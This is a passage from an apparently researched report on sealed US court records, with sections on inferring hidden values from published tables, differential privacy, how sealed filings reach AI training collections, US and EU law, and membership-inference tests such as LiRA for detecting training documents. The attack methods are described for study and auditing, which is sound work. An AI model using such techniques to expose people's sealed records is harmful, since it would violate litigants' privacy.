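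Court tables rarely meet the test's requirements. For a table giving 20 yes-or-no percentages about 100 sealed files, the gap between members and non-members is only √(20/100) = 0.45 standard deviations, and the test would catch about 3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The tester must already know all 20 answers for the person and have accurate reference frequencies. If the reference group differs systematically from the pool, for example in ancestry, many people who were never in the pool will score high. Researchers combine weak evidence in much the same way when they test whether a document was in a language model's training data.

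### Differential privacy

Grouping and rounding deal with one table at a time, and the danger comes from combining tables. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a guarantee that covers any combination, differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, which one version may lack or replace with another. A method of publishing, M, is differentially private if for every set S of possible results

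Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

The publisher adds random noise so that any result is almost as likely without a person's true record as with it. A smaller ε (epsilon) makes this guarantee stronger, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero.

A publisher can release a count with δ = 0 by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published number of wiretap orders would usually be off by about one.

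The formula limits the true positive rate of any membership test to e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, a test can identify at most about 2.7% of members, plus δ, however many weak clues it combines.

The same limit applies to reconstruction. Suppose an outsider knows every record except one and considers two possible values for it. The published result can change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^ε. If a sealed sentence is equally likely to be 30 or 90 months beforehand, then at ε = 1 the outsider can become at most 73% sure of either value. When several tables are published, their values of ε add up, so ten tables at ε = 0.1 each are no worse than one table at ε = 1. Grouping and rounding have no comparable rule, so a publisher who relies on them must look for dangerous combinations like the six totals above.

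Adding noise makes published figures less accurate, mainly for small groups. The Sentencing Commission counts any sentence longer than 470 months as 470, so one person can change a total by at most 470 months. At ε = 1, the noise in that total would typically be about 470 months. That would change the average by 0.007 months for the 66,662 people sentenced nationally, but by 39 months for the 12 people in the opening example, making the figure worthless. A small court would do better to publish no average, or one that covers several years.

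The Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 results. When Abowd and colleagues applied the same system to the 2010 data, the attack was right about the unusual people 21.7% of the time, hardly better than the 20.9% from proportional random guessing. When they instead swapped half of all households, the attack was right 76.4% of the time.

The formal guarantee is much less impressive than that result. For the state-level data, ε was 10.6, and e^10.6 is about 40,000, so the limit on the odds is very loose. Under a standard calculation, an attacker's chance of inferring some attribute could rise more than 99 percentage points above the baseline. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) lowers that limit to 52 points. For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, it limits the rise to less than 0.001 points. The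 protection depends heavily on what the attacker wants to know and how rare it is, and the census experiment tested only one kind of attack.

Critics think the loss of accuracy was too great. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that adding error to every figure below state level would significantly reduce the value of census data for research, all to prevent an attack that nobody would bother to carry out. The government has since sided with them on noise. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to use noise in any statistical product. The two agencies must prefer coarser figures and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban includes swapping, and acknowledges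 that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration of its new approach in mid-2027.

The order does not bind the courts or the Sentencing Commission, which belongs to the judicial branch. They face the same choice, but court statistics exist partly to let the public check on judges. A deliberately inaccurate count of secret orders may therefore look like another form of secrecy, even if the publisher states the size of the error. A judge or a clerk would have to explain that an error of one or two in a total of several thousand makes no difference to public scrutiny.

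### Totals about secret orders

Sometimes courts lack totals for their own sealed orders. Judges issue sealed orders for electronic surveillance one at a time, and compiling figures would require each judge to reveal confidential numbers to somebody. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would let courts publish these totals, and evidence that officials had followed the rules, while the orders stay sealed.

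When a judge issues an order, the judge also posts a cryptographic commitment to a public record. This string of characters hides the order's contents, which the judge can reveal later but cannot change. Investigators and the companies that hold the data post commitments to their own steps. They can then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that it handed over no more than the order required.

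For the totals, the scheme uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their numbers. Suppose three courts have issued 4, 9 and 2 orders. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it and gives one piece to each court:

| | Piece for court A | Piece for court B | Piece for court C | Orders issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
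| Court A | 31 | −12 | −15 | 4 |
| Court B | −20 | 8 | 21 | 9 |
| Court C | 5 | 17 | −20 | 2 |
| Column total | 16 | 13 | −14 | 15 |

Each court sees one column and announces only its total. The three totals add up to 15, the true number of orders, and no court has seen another's count. In practice the pieces come from a large fixed range, so a single piece reveals nothing about the count it came from. Frankle and colleagues arranged the calculation to follow the hierarchy of the federal courts and found that it ran efficiently at the scale of the whole judiciary.

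The cryptography protects the numbers that go into the total, but people can still draw conclusions from the total. If courts A and B pool their counts of 4 and 9, they can subtract them from the total of 15 and learn that court C issued two orders. An outsider who learns the two counts from unsealed dockets can do the same. The courts could add differentially private noise as part of the joint calculation, so that nobody sees the exact total.

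The public record of commitments can also leak information. Each entry shows that a judge issued an order, and when, though it conceals what the order says. If an arrest in the same town makes the news a week later, the date may be enough to connect the order to the arrest. Posting all of a month's entries on the same day would make that harder, though the public would learn of each order a little later.

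## How sealed records can reach training data, and which rules apply

Protected text from court records can reach a language model's training data in several ways. Someone may copy a record before a judge seals it, or a filer may publish details that the rules required them to redact. Someone may also break into a closed file, or a court, police force or law firm may train a model on its own closed files. Late seals and missed redactions leave protected text in public archives, and developers train models on those archives. There is no public evidence that a stolen sealed file, or one held inside an institution, has ever become training data.

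### How court records enter text collections

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of about 256 gigabytes of legal text from 35 sources, assembled at Stanford so that others could train models on it. The collection includes all the judicial opinions on CourtListener and many filings from the RECAP Archive, the part of CourtListener that holds documents from PACER. The researchers downloaded filings only back to 2018 because CourtListener limits the rate of downloads. The filings are more likely than the opinions to contain sealed material, since they include briefs and attached exhibits, which parties often ask judges to seal.

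General collections contain court text too. Willison (2025), in *common-pile/caselaw_access_project*, describes a set of 6.7 million American cases, some from CourtListener and most from nearly 40 million scanned pages of decisions going back 365 years. The set is part of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text whose makers used it to train the Comma language models. The cases are mainly published decisions, so the set should contain fewer sealed documents than a collection of filings. The largest commercial developers do not publish their training sets, so outsiders cannot check whether a document is in them.

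The Stanford researchers left privacy mostly to the courts. They reasoned that each court had already decided what to publish, and that litigants could have asked a judge for more protection. They also feared that automatic redaction would damage the text, for example by removing the names of the cases and judges that a ruling cites. CourtListener already removes Social Security numbers that the courts miss, and the researchers ran a second program to check that none remained. This was careful by the standards of 2022. None of the papers they reviewed on five major training sets or models, including GPT-3, reported filtering out sensitive personal information.

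Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that the mosaic effect might still let someone deduce a litigant's identity from the details of a pseudonymous or partly sealed case. They answered that such litigants have exactly the protection the law gives them. But the law may give them more protection after the collection has copied their files.

### Records sealed after someone copied them

Sealed documents sometimes get into CourtListener's archive. Free Law Project, which runs it, says that its safeguards can fail through human error, that filers forget to mark documents as sealed, and that some realize only after filing that a document reveals something confidential. PACER holds about two billion documents, and a judge can seal any of them at any time. The only way to check which have been sealed is to look up each one, which would take 63 years at one document a second.

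The archive therefore depends on people to report sealed documents. It generally removes a document after receiving a valid sealing order or confirming that the document is no longer on PACER, but it may keep one that has attracted a lot of attention, because removing it would achieve little. For public documents without a sealing order, Free Law Project's *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy* offers only to keep the page out of search engines. The page stays online, and the block doesn't affect anyone who downloads documents through CourtListener's API, as the Stanford team did.

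Taking a document off CourtListener also leaves other copies in place. Henderson and colleagues ask people to get a document removed from the original source before notifying them, and then they update the Pile of Law. They will consider exceptions for especially harmful documents. Suppose a company files an exhibit in 2019, the Pile of Law copies it in 2022, and a judge seals it in 2024. The company's lawyer has to notify CourtListener, then the Pile of Law, and then everyone who downloaded the collection in the meantime, most of whom the lawyer cannot identify. A model trained on the collection in 2023 does not change. Copying before a judge seals the filing is probably the most common way for a sealed record to reach a public model, but nobody seems to have counted how many filings in these collections judges later sealed.

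Other records are sealed at first and later become public, often within weeks in criminal cases. A developer who copied one after a judge unsealed it copied a public record, even if the docket still mentions the old seal.

### Details that filers failed to redact

The Federal Judicial Center has measured how often filers break the rule on redacting Social Security and taxpayer numbers. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings*, it reviewed 4.7 million documents from 37 randomly selected days in 2022 and found 22,391 unredacted numbers, linked to 8,300 people, in 4,524 documents. That is about one document in a thousand. If those days were typical, filers published about 45,000 such documents that year. Senator Ron Wyden complained to the Chief Justice in 2022 about the courts' failure to protect this information, and the judiciary's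 rule-makers are now considering stronger rules.

Software can easily find Social Security numbers because they have a fixed format, but a child's name, which filers must also redact, looks like any other name. A filter that uses context might do better. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model on immigration appeals, some of which use initials in place of the applicant's name, to predict from a paragraph whether the board had hidden the name. The model was more likely to recommend hiding the name when the paragraph mentioned asylum or torture, which matches the federal rules. But it scored only about 80% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so a filter like it would still let many names through.

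Collections may also contain the names that Bland and colleagues found under black boxes, because software that converts PDFs to plain text generally ignores shapes drawn over the characters. Nobody appears to have checked the collections for these names.

### Software flaws and the 2025 breach

A flaw in a court's website can expose a sealed file to the public. Law360 reports that the security researcher Jason Parker, while probing a court records site, could easily open a sealed order that gave children new names for their protection. Web crawlers copy pages they can access, so one could in principle collect such an order for a training set. No published case shows that this has happened.

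The most serious known breach affected the federal courts' filing system. In August 2025, *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) linked it to weaknesses that intruders had also exploited in 2020. A week later, *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the attackers had used stolen credentials and an outdated server, and had searched specifically for sealed records. They targeted courts in at least three federal circuits and cases involving espionage, fraud and money laundering, according to *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The New York Times (2025) reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible, though it was unclear which Russian body. In September, more than 20 federal courts stopped anyone from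 viewing sealed documents electronically, according to *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials and on a report that journalists saw only in part. None of them indicates that the thieves published the files, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep them secret. If it trained a model on them, outsiders would probably never be able to test it. The breach could also have supplied training data for models that the public uses, but there is no evidence that it did.

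### Models trained on closed files

Courts, police forces and law firms hold closed files lawfully and could train models on them. A tool for anonymising judgments, for example, normally has to learn from judgments that still contain the names. There seems to be no published account of any of them training a model on sealed files. If one did, it could check its own records to see which files it had used, so nobody would need to infer this from the model's behaviour. The risk to outsiders would begin when the model left the institution, for instance if a software supplier trained it on one client's files and then sold it to others.

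An assistant can also read court records that its developer never used for training. Since at least July 2026, Free Law Project has offered a connector that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT search CourtListener during a conversation. Anyone testing what a model learned in training has to switch off such tools. Otherwise, the model may answer correctly only because CourtListener still holds the document.

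### Why the route matters

The route by which sealed records reach training data determines the base rate, which is the share of candidate records in that data. It also determines whether a model could have learned the same text from public copies.

| How the record got out | Base rate for a publicly available model | Other public copies |
|---|---|---|
| A judge sealed it after others had copied it | High if the developer used a collection known to contain it, otherwise uncertain | Usually some, often with citations or press reports |
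| The filer missed a redaction | The same | Some, even after the court replaces the document |
| Someone used a software flaw or a breach | Close to zero | None, unless someone posted the file |
| An institution trained on its own files | Close to zero, though high for the institution's own model | None |

A record that a judge sealed late may well have been in the training data, but a model could have learned its contents from another copy. A record sealed from the day of filing usually has no other copies, so if a model reproduced a page of it, that would be strong evidence of a leak. A faint statistical signal would be much less convincing, because such a record was so unlikely to be in the training data.

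A tester needs to know when the party filed the document, when the judge sealed it and when the developer copied its sources. For example, a brief filed in 2015 is probably not in the first version of the Pile of Law, because its compilers collected filings only from 2018 onward.

### Whether a US sealing order reaches existing copies

A seal closes the court's own file, but it is much less clear whether a seal can make outsiders delete their copies. A federal judge in New York tried to do this in 2020. The judge sealed an eight-year-old employment case and ordered CourtListener to remove the docket and filings, which had been public for years, according to *Victory For Public Access To Court Documents* (Carver, 2020), written for Free Law Project. The judge also ordered Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo to drop the case from their search results, and a law firm to delete a blog post about it.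 The order did not mention Lexis and Westlaw, the expensive legal databases, so their subscribers might have kept reading a case that was closed to everyone else.

Free Law Project blocked access to the case and objected. Citing Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which limits whom a court's injunction can bind, it argued that it was not a party, had obtained the documents independently and had been given no chance to be heard. It also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of lawfully obtained information. In December the judge unsealed the case, holding that a litigant's general worries about reputation and job prospects could not overcome the public's right of access. Because there was no longer a seal to enforce, the judge did not decide whether a valid seal would bind an archive.

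Much depends on the policy of whoever holds the copy. CourtListener generally complies with valid orders, but a developer who downloaded the same document may have no policy at all. No reported sealing order appears to have been directed at a trained model. The First Amendment argument would be weaker for a developer who knowingly used stolen files, because it depends on having obtained the information lawfully.

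### The European test for anonymous data

European law depends instead on whether information concerns an identifiable person. If it does, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, even if the information is already public. The GDPR covers organisations based in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there, so it would rarely help an American litigant against an American developer. Free Law Project (2018) described answering removal requests, including those from Europe, with the same delisting from search engines.

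Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities set out three criteria for it, asking whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which now brings those authorities together, adopted a draft update in July 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the public could comment on it until October 30. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn the criteria into conditions:

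- No Record Isolation: no unique combination of values in the data relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a conclusion about one identifiable person that depends on the data itself, could affect that person's rights or interests, and could not come from general knowledge.

Data that meets all three conditions is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but its holder must examine whether the failure makes anyone identifiable. The EDPB treats subtraction from published totals as a way of drawing forbidden inferences, as in the example of the sealed 90-month sentence. Membership inference can be another way. In the EDPB's example, someone works out that Alex's record was in a dataset of rowing club members, and so learns that Alex belongs to the club.

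The third condition requires some way to tell whether a conclusion depends on a person's own record. If nobody can trace the reasoning, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, with and without that record. If the conclusion follows only from the version that includes the record, the data relates to that person. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, as do reference models, which a tester trains with or without a given record to learn how each case behaves. If a method correctly guesses one employee's salary but gives no way to tell whose it is, it has not identified anybody.

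### Who could identify the person

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that a dataset can be personal data in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). A court that publishes an anonymised judgment still has the parties' names, so the judgment remains personal data for the court, but it might be anonymous for a developer who has no realistic means of identifying the parties.

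The EDPB limits that argument. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data on, and the recipient may be able to identify people, the data counts as personal for both. This could apply to a developer who releases a text collection publicly. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court of Justice considered what investigative journalists could find out, since they were among the release's intended readers. Investigative journalists read published judgments too. The EDPB also expects search agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically.

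The EDPB usually disregards unlawful means of identification because it assumes that people obey the law. That assumption does not hold if there is evidence to the contrary, such as weak enforcement, poorly protected data or earlier breaches in comparable situations. After 2025, an organisation would have difficulty arguing that its data is anonymous because the names are in a sealed American court file.

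The European Commission has proposed redefining personal data in line with *EDPS v SRB* in its Digital Omnibus package. According to National Law Review, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, expressed clear unease about the new definition in February 2026.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though the model does not store its training text as a set of files. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answered questions from the Irish data protection authority, therefore rejected a general rule that models contain no personal data. Under the opinion, regulators should judge each model separately and treat it as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data,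 that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or that the model would reveal it in response to a query, whether or not the user intended this.

Membership tests are part of the evidence. The EDPB lists them, along with extraction of training text and reconstruction, among the attacks that a developer may need to try. Regulators should consider how many tests the developer ran and how good they were. Passing them shows only that the model resists those attacks, and no single item on the EDPB's list is conclusive. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one open to the public, which would matter for a court that trained a model on its own files. But the developer must still consider what would happen if outsiders gained access.

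If a developer unlawfully trained a model on a sealed file, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the model's later use unlawful. A different company that deploys the model should have checked where the training data came from. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation and the original breach does not affect that operation, though the developer remains responsible for the breach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also in draft, cover the collection stage, where developers often gather people's data without their knowledge.

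This gives developers an interest in weak tests, because a developer who wants to show that a model is anonymous needs the membership test to find nothing. A litigant who suspects that the model was trained on a sealed file needs a positive result. A test that cannot detect training records will find nothing in any model, so a negative result is weak evidence of anonymity unless the tester has shown that the same test detects records known to be in the training data.

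## Testing whether one document was in a model's training data

A tester has to decide whether a developer trained a model on a particular document or on similar data without it. The tester usually has only the finished model, so the evidence must come from how the model handles the document. Most tests use only the model's loss on the text.

### Why a model's loss carries information

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives probability p to the token that follows, its loss there is ln(1/p), which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 2.30 when p is 10%. The loss on a document is the average over its tokens, measured in nats. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss on the training text. A document should therefore have a slightly lower loss if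 it was in the training data than if it was not.

The simplest test counts a document as a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest members, only 48% were members, because some pictures have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

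Court filings would cause the same trouble. A routine motion to extend a deadline reuses phrases from thousands of other motions, so any model trained on legal text will have a low loss on it. An affidavit full of unusual names and sums of money will have a high loss even if it was in the training data. The raw loss mostly measures how ordinary the wording is, so the tester needs to estimate what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the document.

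### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, gets this estimate from reference models:

1. The tester collects text that resembles the target model's training data and trains many reference models on random halves of it. Each document is then in the training data of about half the models.
2. The tester measures the loss on the document in every reference model. This gives two sets of numbers, one from models trained with the document and one from models trained without it.
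3. The tester fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to each set.
4. The tester measures the target model's loss on the document and divides its probability density under the "with" curve by its density under the "without" curve.
5. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the tester counts the document as a member.

The table applies this to two filings, with invented values and a standard deviation of 0.05 for every curve.

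| Filing | Average loss, models trained with it | Average loss, models trained without it | Loss in the target model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affidavit | 2.10 | 2.16 | 2.08 | 3.3 |
| Motion to extend a deadline | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.0 |

The target model's loss is much lower on the motion than on the affidavit, so the simple test would rank the motion as more likely to have been in the training data. LiRA provides no evidence either way about the motion, because its loss of 1.51 is halfway between the two averages. The affidavit's loss of 2.08 is 3.3 times as likely if the affidavit was in the training data as if it was not. This is some evidence that it was, but a model trained without the affidavit would have a loss that low or lower about one time in 18.

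According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any false positive rate uses the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here the full observation would be the entire model, with all its parameters, and nobody can calculate its probability. LiRA replaces the model with a single number, so it may miss evidence elsewhere in the model.

Offline LiRA, a version that needs less compute, uses only reference models trained without the document. It measures how unusual the target model's loss would be for a model not trained on the text. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, it identified at most 20% fewer members than the full version at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also suits sealed records because the tester does not have to train dozens of new models on them.

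Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the reference models shared no training data with the target, so the tester doesn't need the developer's own data. The tester does need data of the same kind and must roughly copy the developer's training method. That is realistic for models whose developers publish their methods and much harder for commercial ones.

### Why success should be read at low false positive rates

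Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An average like this can hide how much a test reveals about particular people. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary tests, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless.

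"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends choosing a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members that a test wrongly calls members) and reporting the true positive rate (the share of members it catches) at that setting. On an image classifier, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a simple test based on the model's loss caught no members, and the paper's likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) caught 8.4%. On a small language model trained for 20 passes over its text, LiRA caught 1.4% at the same false positive rate, although it was right about 66% of the time on average.

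The same standard suits a dispute over a sealed record. A false positive would implicate a developer that never had the file, or convince a litigant that the file had leaked when it hadn't. A test that is right two times in three isn't accurate enough to support either conclusion.

### What thousands of reference models achieved

LiRA needs so much compute that researchers had not tried it on large language models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes it as the gold standard for high-precision inference but impractical to scale, since it can require hundreds of reference models. Many researchers had used weaker tests that need no reference models, and these often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether they failed because the tests were too weak or because the models leaked too little information about their training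 data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and used 128 of them for each test. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each trained on up to 50 million web documents. In the main experiment, the models trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, and larger models received proportionally more data.

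| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size but never reached 0.7. The researchers had expected similar results across sizes and could not fully explain the uneven pattern. When they instead trained every model on the same amount of data, larger models were consistently easier to test.

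Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power would not have helped much. The low scores therefore come mainly from a weak signal, at least for tests that use the loss.

Membership inference had a higher AUC when a model saw its training data more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on all its data once, and the AUC was 0.620. When they trained it on half the data twice, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC was 0.744. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. But the gains were mostly at high false positive rates. At the lowest rates, the test did no better after the second pass than after the first, and sometimes did worse.

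Individual results were also unstable. For many documents, LiRA had a close to 50% chance of recognising them as members, and this chance varied by about 14 percentage points on average with the order of the training data and the choice of target model. Longer documents and those that came late in training were easier to detect. A tester who reports one positive result should therefore repeat the test with fresh reference models.

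### Detection and extraction are different things

A person whose sealed file was in the training data may care most about whether the model will reveal it. Getting a model to output long passages of its training text is called extraction. Many researchers had assumed that documents that are easy to detect in the training data are also easy to extract, because both seem to depend on memorisation, a model's retention of specific training text.

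Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. For the training document most exposed to extraction, that probability was about 1 in 100,000, so someone would need roughly 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the passage at least once. They found no correlation between a document's LiRA score and how easily it could be extracted.

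These models were small and had seen each document once, and larger models can reproduce some training text. Even so, the result shows that a positive membership test does not mean the model will output the sealed text, and that a model may have trained on a document even if attempts to extract it fail.

### A controlled test of a single exposure

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., October 2026) provides the cleanest measurement so far of how a single exposure to a document affects a model. The researchers used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its exact order. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version, replacing a tiny part of the data with their own documents.

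The researchers chose 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. The reference was the institute's model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, and no real tester would have such a good reference. For the main results, the researchers used 4,832 pairs of real documents that they had checked against the earlier training data, inserting the chosen document from each pair once.

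The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure does affect the model. But the average gain was only 0.022 nats per token, and documents varied by more than that for other reasons. The table shows how well the researchers could identify individual members using different references.

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
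|---|---|---|
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| A run with the same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The published model from before the last stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Nothing (best of seven tests) | 0.566 | 1.6% |

A tester who could repeat the developer's training would do almost as well as one with the perfect reference, but even the test with the perfect reference missed 96 of every 100 members of the training data.

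Adjusting each score for noise raised the share of training documents detected from 3.8% to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each document type raised it to 31.4%. Without the noise adjustment, separate thresholds detected 52% of short posts from question-and-answer forums but only 5.5% of scientific papers. A long legal brief seems closer to a scientific paper, though nobody appears to have run this experiment on court filings.

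The number of copies made a larger difference. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected about 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. A filing that several archives copied before a judge sealed it might therefore be detectable.

Developers usually train a model further to turn it into an assistant, and this weakened the signal. After the full process, 89% of the average gain remained, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. But the experiment covered only the last stage of training, and most documents enter during the much longer stage before it, which used 4 trillion tokens for this model. The researchers could not afford to repeat that stage.

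### Evidence from larger models

Nobody has published a LiRA test on a model close in size to the largest current ones. The best evidence on larger models comes from tests that need no reference models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tried 15 such tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members on date, quality and vocabulary where possible, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data.

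The best test, which is also one of the oldest, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. Its average AUC was 0.68. The average over all the tests rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Detection gets somewhat easier as models grow, but the improvement may be leveling off.

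Much of the success came from collections of short mathematics problems written to a fixed format. The tests that worked at all averaged 0.86 on these collections and 0.59 on everything else. Three other tests, trained on labelled examples of members and non-members, did no better overall. The main findings also held on several other open models, including OLMo 3.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the exercise without matching members to non-members. The AUC of individual tests changed by as much as 0.42, rising for some and falling for others. A tester therefore has to set the threshold on documents that resemble the suspected one and were definitely not in the training data. Such documents are hard to find for court records. Public filings from the same years may have been in the training data, and filings from after the model's training differ in their dates, names and events. The ideal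 comparison would be other sealed records that never left the court's custody, which few testers can obtain.

### Models fine-tuned on a small collection

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised collection. A law firm or police force that trained a model on its own closed files would probably do it this way. There is reason to expect fine-tuned models to reveal more, because the collection is small and the developer may train on it several times. Hayes and colleagues found that such repetition raises the AUC.

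Simple tests have not found a strong signal, though. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.56 and 0.59 for older baseline tests on fine-tuned models. Shi and colleagues got AUCs of about 0.6 on the example conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2. None of these tests use reference models, and tests without them perform poorly everywhere, so the results are weak evidence of how well LiRA would do.

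Evidence from other kinds of models suggests that the training method matters as much as the size of the collection. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA mainly on image classifiers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of members in a model trained as in the original LiRA experiments. Standard techniques that keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images, as fine-tuning does, cut it to 0.5% and made the model more accurate. An institution that fine-tunes carefully may therefore expose its files less than the size of its collection suggests, while one that runs many passes over a few thousand files may expose them more.

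Such an institution can run the test itself before anyone outside gets the model, since it has both the files and a list of those it used for training. Some secure research facilities that hold sensitive data already do this. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) describe membership tests as a standard part of these facilities' audits. LiRA requires many reference models for each model under review, so they look for a substitute that takes less computation. They found that some statistics calculated from a model's parameters alone are associated with how well LiRA works. These statistics could help an auditor decide which models to test fully, but the experiments covered only small networks for images and tables.

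### How the base rate changes a positive result

The true and false positive rates give the chance of a positive result for documents known to be members and non-members, respectively. A litigant needs the chance that a document is a member given a positive result, which also depends on the base rate, the share of members among the documents tested.

Suppose a tester has 100,000 sealed records, 100 of which were in a model's training data, and a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. These values are invented, but they are close to what Banaei and colleagues measured. The test correctly flags 5 of the 100 records that were in the training data and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 that were not. About 0.5% of its 1,004 positive results are correct.

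In general, if π is the base rate, the share of positive results that are correct is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The same test gives very different answers at different base rates:

| Base rate | Chance of membership after a positive result | Chance of membership after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
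| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 49% |

The test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 5. That can matter for a record that a judge sealed after others had copied it. A record sealed from the day it was filed has odds close to zero before the test, so they stay low even after a positive result. A negative result barely changes the odds, because the test misses 95% of members.

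When the prior probability of membership is 1 in 1,000, a positive result is more likely right than wrong only if the false positive rate is below 0.005%, assuming the same true positive rate. Measuring a rate that low requires many documents known to be outside the training data, since only 1 in 20,000 of them should test positive. Banaei and colleagues had 4,832, so their threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depended on the five highest scores among them.

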